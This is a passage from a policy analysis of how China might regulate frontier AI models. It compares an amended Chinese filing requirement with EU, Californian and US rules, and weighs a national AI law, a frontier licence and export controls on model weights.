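
Schneider argues that open release benefits many people a little, while the harms fall on a security state that doesn't want everyone to have hacking tools. Zakaria judged open release more likely after Kimi K3 came out without any visible fuss. Ottinger worries that everyone with enough expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the industry. Irene Zhang points to China's long record of secret strategic projects, including its early nuclear weapons programme, and thinks a model would be easier to hide than a factory.

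In two of the three stories, the CAC adds cyber risk to the filing. In the first, it does so after the dangerous model is already loose, while in the third it does so beforehand and uses the test results to choose which model the state will keep. None of the stories includes a test for biological weapons. The stories are fiction, but the four people who wrote them follow Chinese AI policy closely, and hacking was the only danger they expected to make the regulator act.

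Events since July look most like the first story, with a little of the second. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, but only for two weeks and on its own initiative. The weights were public by 22 October, when EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) appeared. This is fairly weak evidence about what Beijing would do with a Mythos-level model, since GLM-5.3 was probably somewhat less capable.

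### European and American yardsticks

Zhang and colleagues describe the rules in Europe and in US states, and Hogue-Spears describes the US federal measures of June 2026. The table compares what brings a model under each set of rules, what evidence the authorities get, and what they can do with it.

| Rules | Trigger | Evidence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Chinese filing | Public service in mainland China | Safety policy, capability tests, official tests | Withhold acceptance |
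| EU code of practice (2025) | Model's size and capability | Safety framework, tests during development, incident reports | Enforce the underlying law |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large frontier developer | Published safety framework, incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Designation by the director of the National Security Agency | Up to 30 days' access before release; a classified cyber benchmark | None; companies volunteer |
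| US export restriction, 12 June 2026 | Two named Anthropic models | No regular filing | Bar foreign users |

The amended filing would collect much the same evidence as the European code, but it would give officials more power because developers would have to wait for a regulator to accept each model before launch. Neither the EU nor California requires this. A $1 million fine is trivial for a leading developer, while a two-month launch delay could cost it far more.

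The filing's trigger is weaker than those of the European and Californian rules, which start from the model or its developer, so a company cannot avoid them just by not opening a public chatbot. The European code also commits developers to lighter tests at set points during a model's life, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing power. A similar Chinese rule could have caught the hypothetical model before engineers began using it in January. The code also asks developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will reach it. Zhang and colleagues' minimum policy includes the higher levels but no estimate. Adding one would be easy and would give officials time to find testers.

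The American measures of June show the risk of a government restricting AI models without a settled procedure. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models three days after their launch. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners at the government's request, though no rule required it to, and released the model broadly after 13 days. The CAC also began controlling launches with little basis in the written rules, so the two countries differ less in practice than in their laws.

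### A national law, a separate licence or export controls

Lawmakers could put the tests in a national AI law, which China still lacks. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), an official of the state planning agency promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up a comprehensive law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Taken literally, that would include training and internal use, which the filing leaves out.

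The timing of any AI law is uncertain. The legislature's 2026 plan lists AI among the subjects for research and drafting, with a first reading only if circumstances allow. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences favours rules for particular fields first and a unified law when conditions are ripe. Among his priorities for the next three to five years is raising algorithm filing and safety assessment from agency rules to a higher legal rank. That would make it harder for the CAC to weaken the filing quietly, but it may come too late for frontier models that need testing in 2027.

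Scholars have drafted laws with different aims. A research group at Zhi's academy published a model law in 2023 that would make providers assess risks before and during deployment and keep a system for managing them. Scholars told Caixin that Zhejiang University's draft of October 2026 responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many steps before launch. A law could serve both aims by removing steps for ordinary apps and adding them for a few frontier models. But lawmakers who mostly hear complaints about delay may only remove steps for ordinary apps.

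A separate frontier licence would be based on a model's capabilities. A company would need permission before it used a sufficiently powerful model widely, sold it or published its weights, even if the company did not run a chatbot. The government could give the job to a new body with its own biologists and no responsibility for political content, so catastrophic-risk tests would not compete with political-content tests for testers' time, as they would inside the CAC. However, China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let agencies create new licences through their own rules, so this would need a law or a State Council decision. The new body would also have to build the relationships with companies that the CAC already has.

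Export controls are the furthest advanced. In July, Sheehan guessed that the Ministry of Commerce (商务部) might give itself a veto over transfers of model weights, as it had with TikTok's algorithm. The draft catalogue of October would give it roughly that power over private transfers above the draft's thresholds. According to the ministry, the draft also adds some technologies related to disease-causing microbes, though in a separate list for biomedicine. But the draft leaves out online access, so it could not support anything like the American restriction of June.

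### Objections and replies

Zhang and colleagues' amended filing would test the chatbot thoroughly and then let the company publish the weights. This is a serious fault, but it is partly a matter of sequence, because regulators need to know which models are dangerous before they can restrict weights sensibly. Finding out takes more time and skill than writing the restriction. If the filing produced those test results, another rule could use them to restrict weights.

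Hogue-Spears' reliance on standards has a different weakness. A standards committee can drop a passage as easily as it can add one, and TC260 dropped its sentence on biological weapons. But standards, unlike laws, can keep up with models. China could also make a frontier standard mandatory, as it plans to do for agent safety, which would make it harder to ignore than the recommended standard the filing now uses.

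A national AI law may take years and consist largely of general principles. The State Council had already announced AI legislation in its work plan for 2023. The law would need only one clause requiring developers to report powerful models before internal use or open release, and regulators could write the details, including any tests, later. Lawmakers could also act without a full AI law, as they did in October 2025 when they added a passage on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

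Developers would object that waiting for a licence could delay their models while American competitors launched. The wait need not be long if only frontier models need a licence. If ten Chinese developers each released four such models a year, and a full evaluation took one team six weeks, the evaluations would take 240 team-weeks, or about five teams working all year. Five good teams would be hard to recruit but not very expensive for a large government.

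Export controls would do more to protect foreigners and Chinese trade secrets than to protect people in China, who could still use a dangerous model at home. But of these designs, only export controls already have a form for companies to fill in before weights leave the country. The commerce ministry could ask for capability-test results on that form and refuse automatic licences for open release to models that scored badly. Another body would have to run the tests because, as Sheehan points out, the ministry does not test models.
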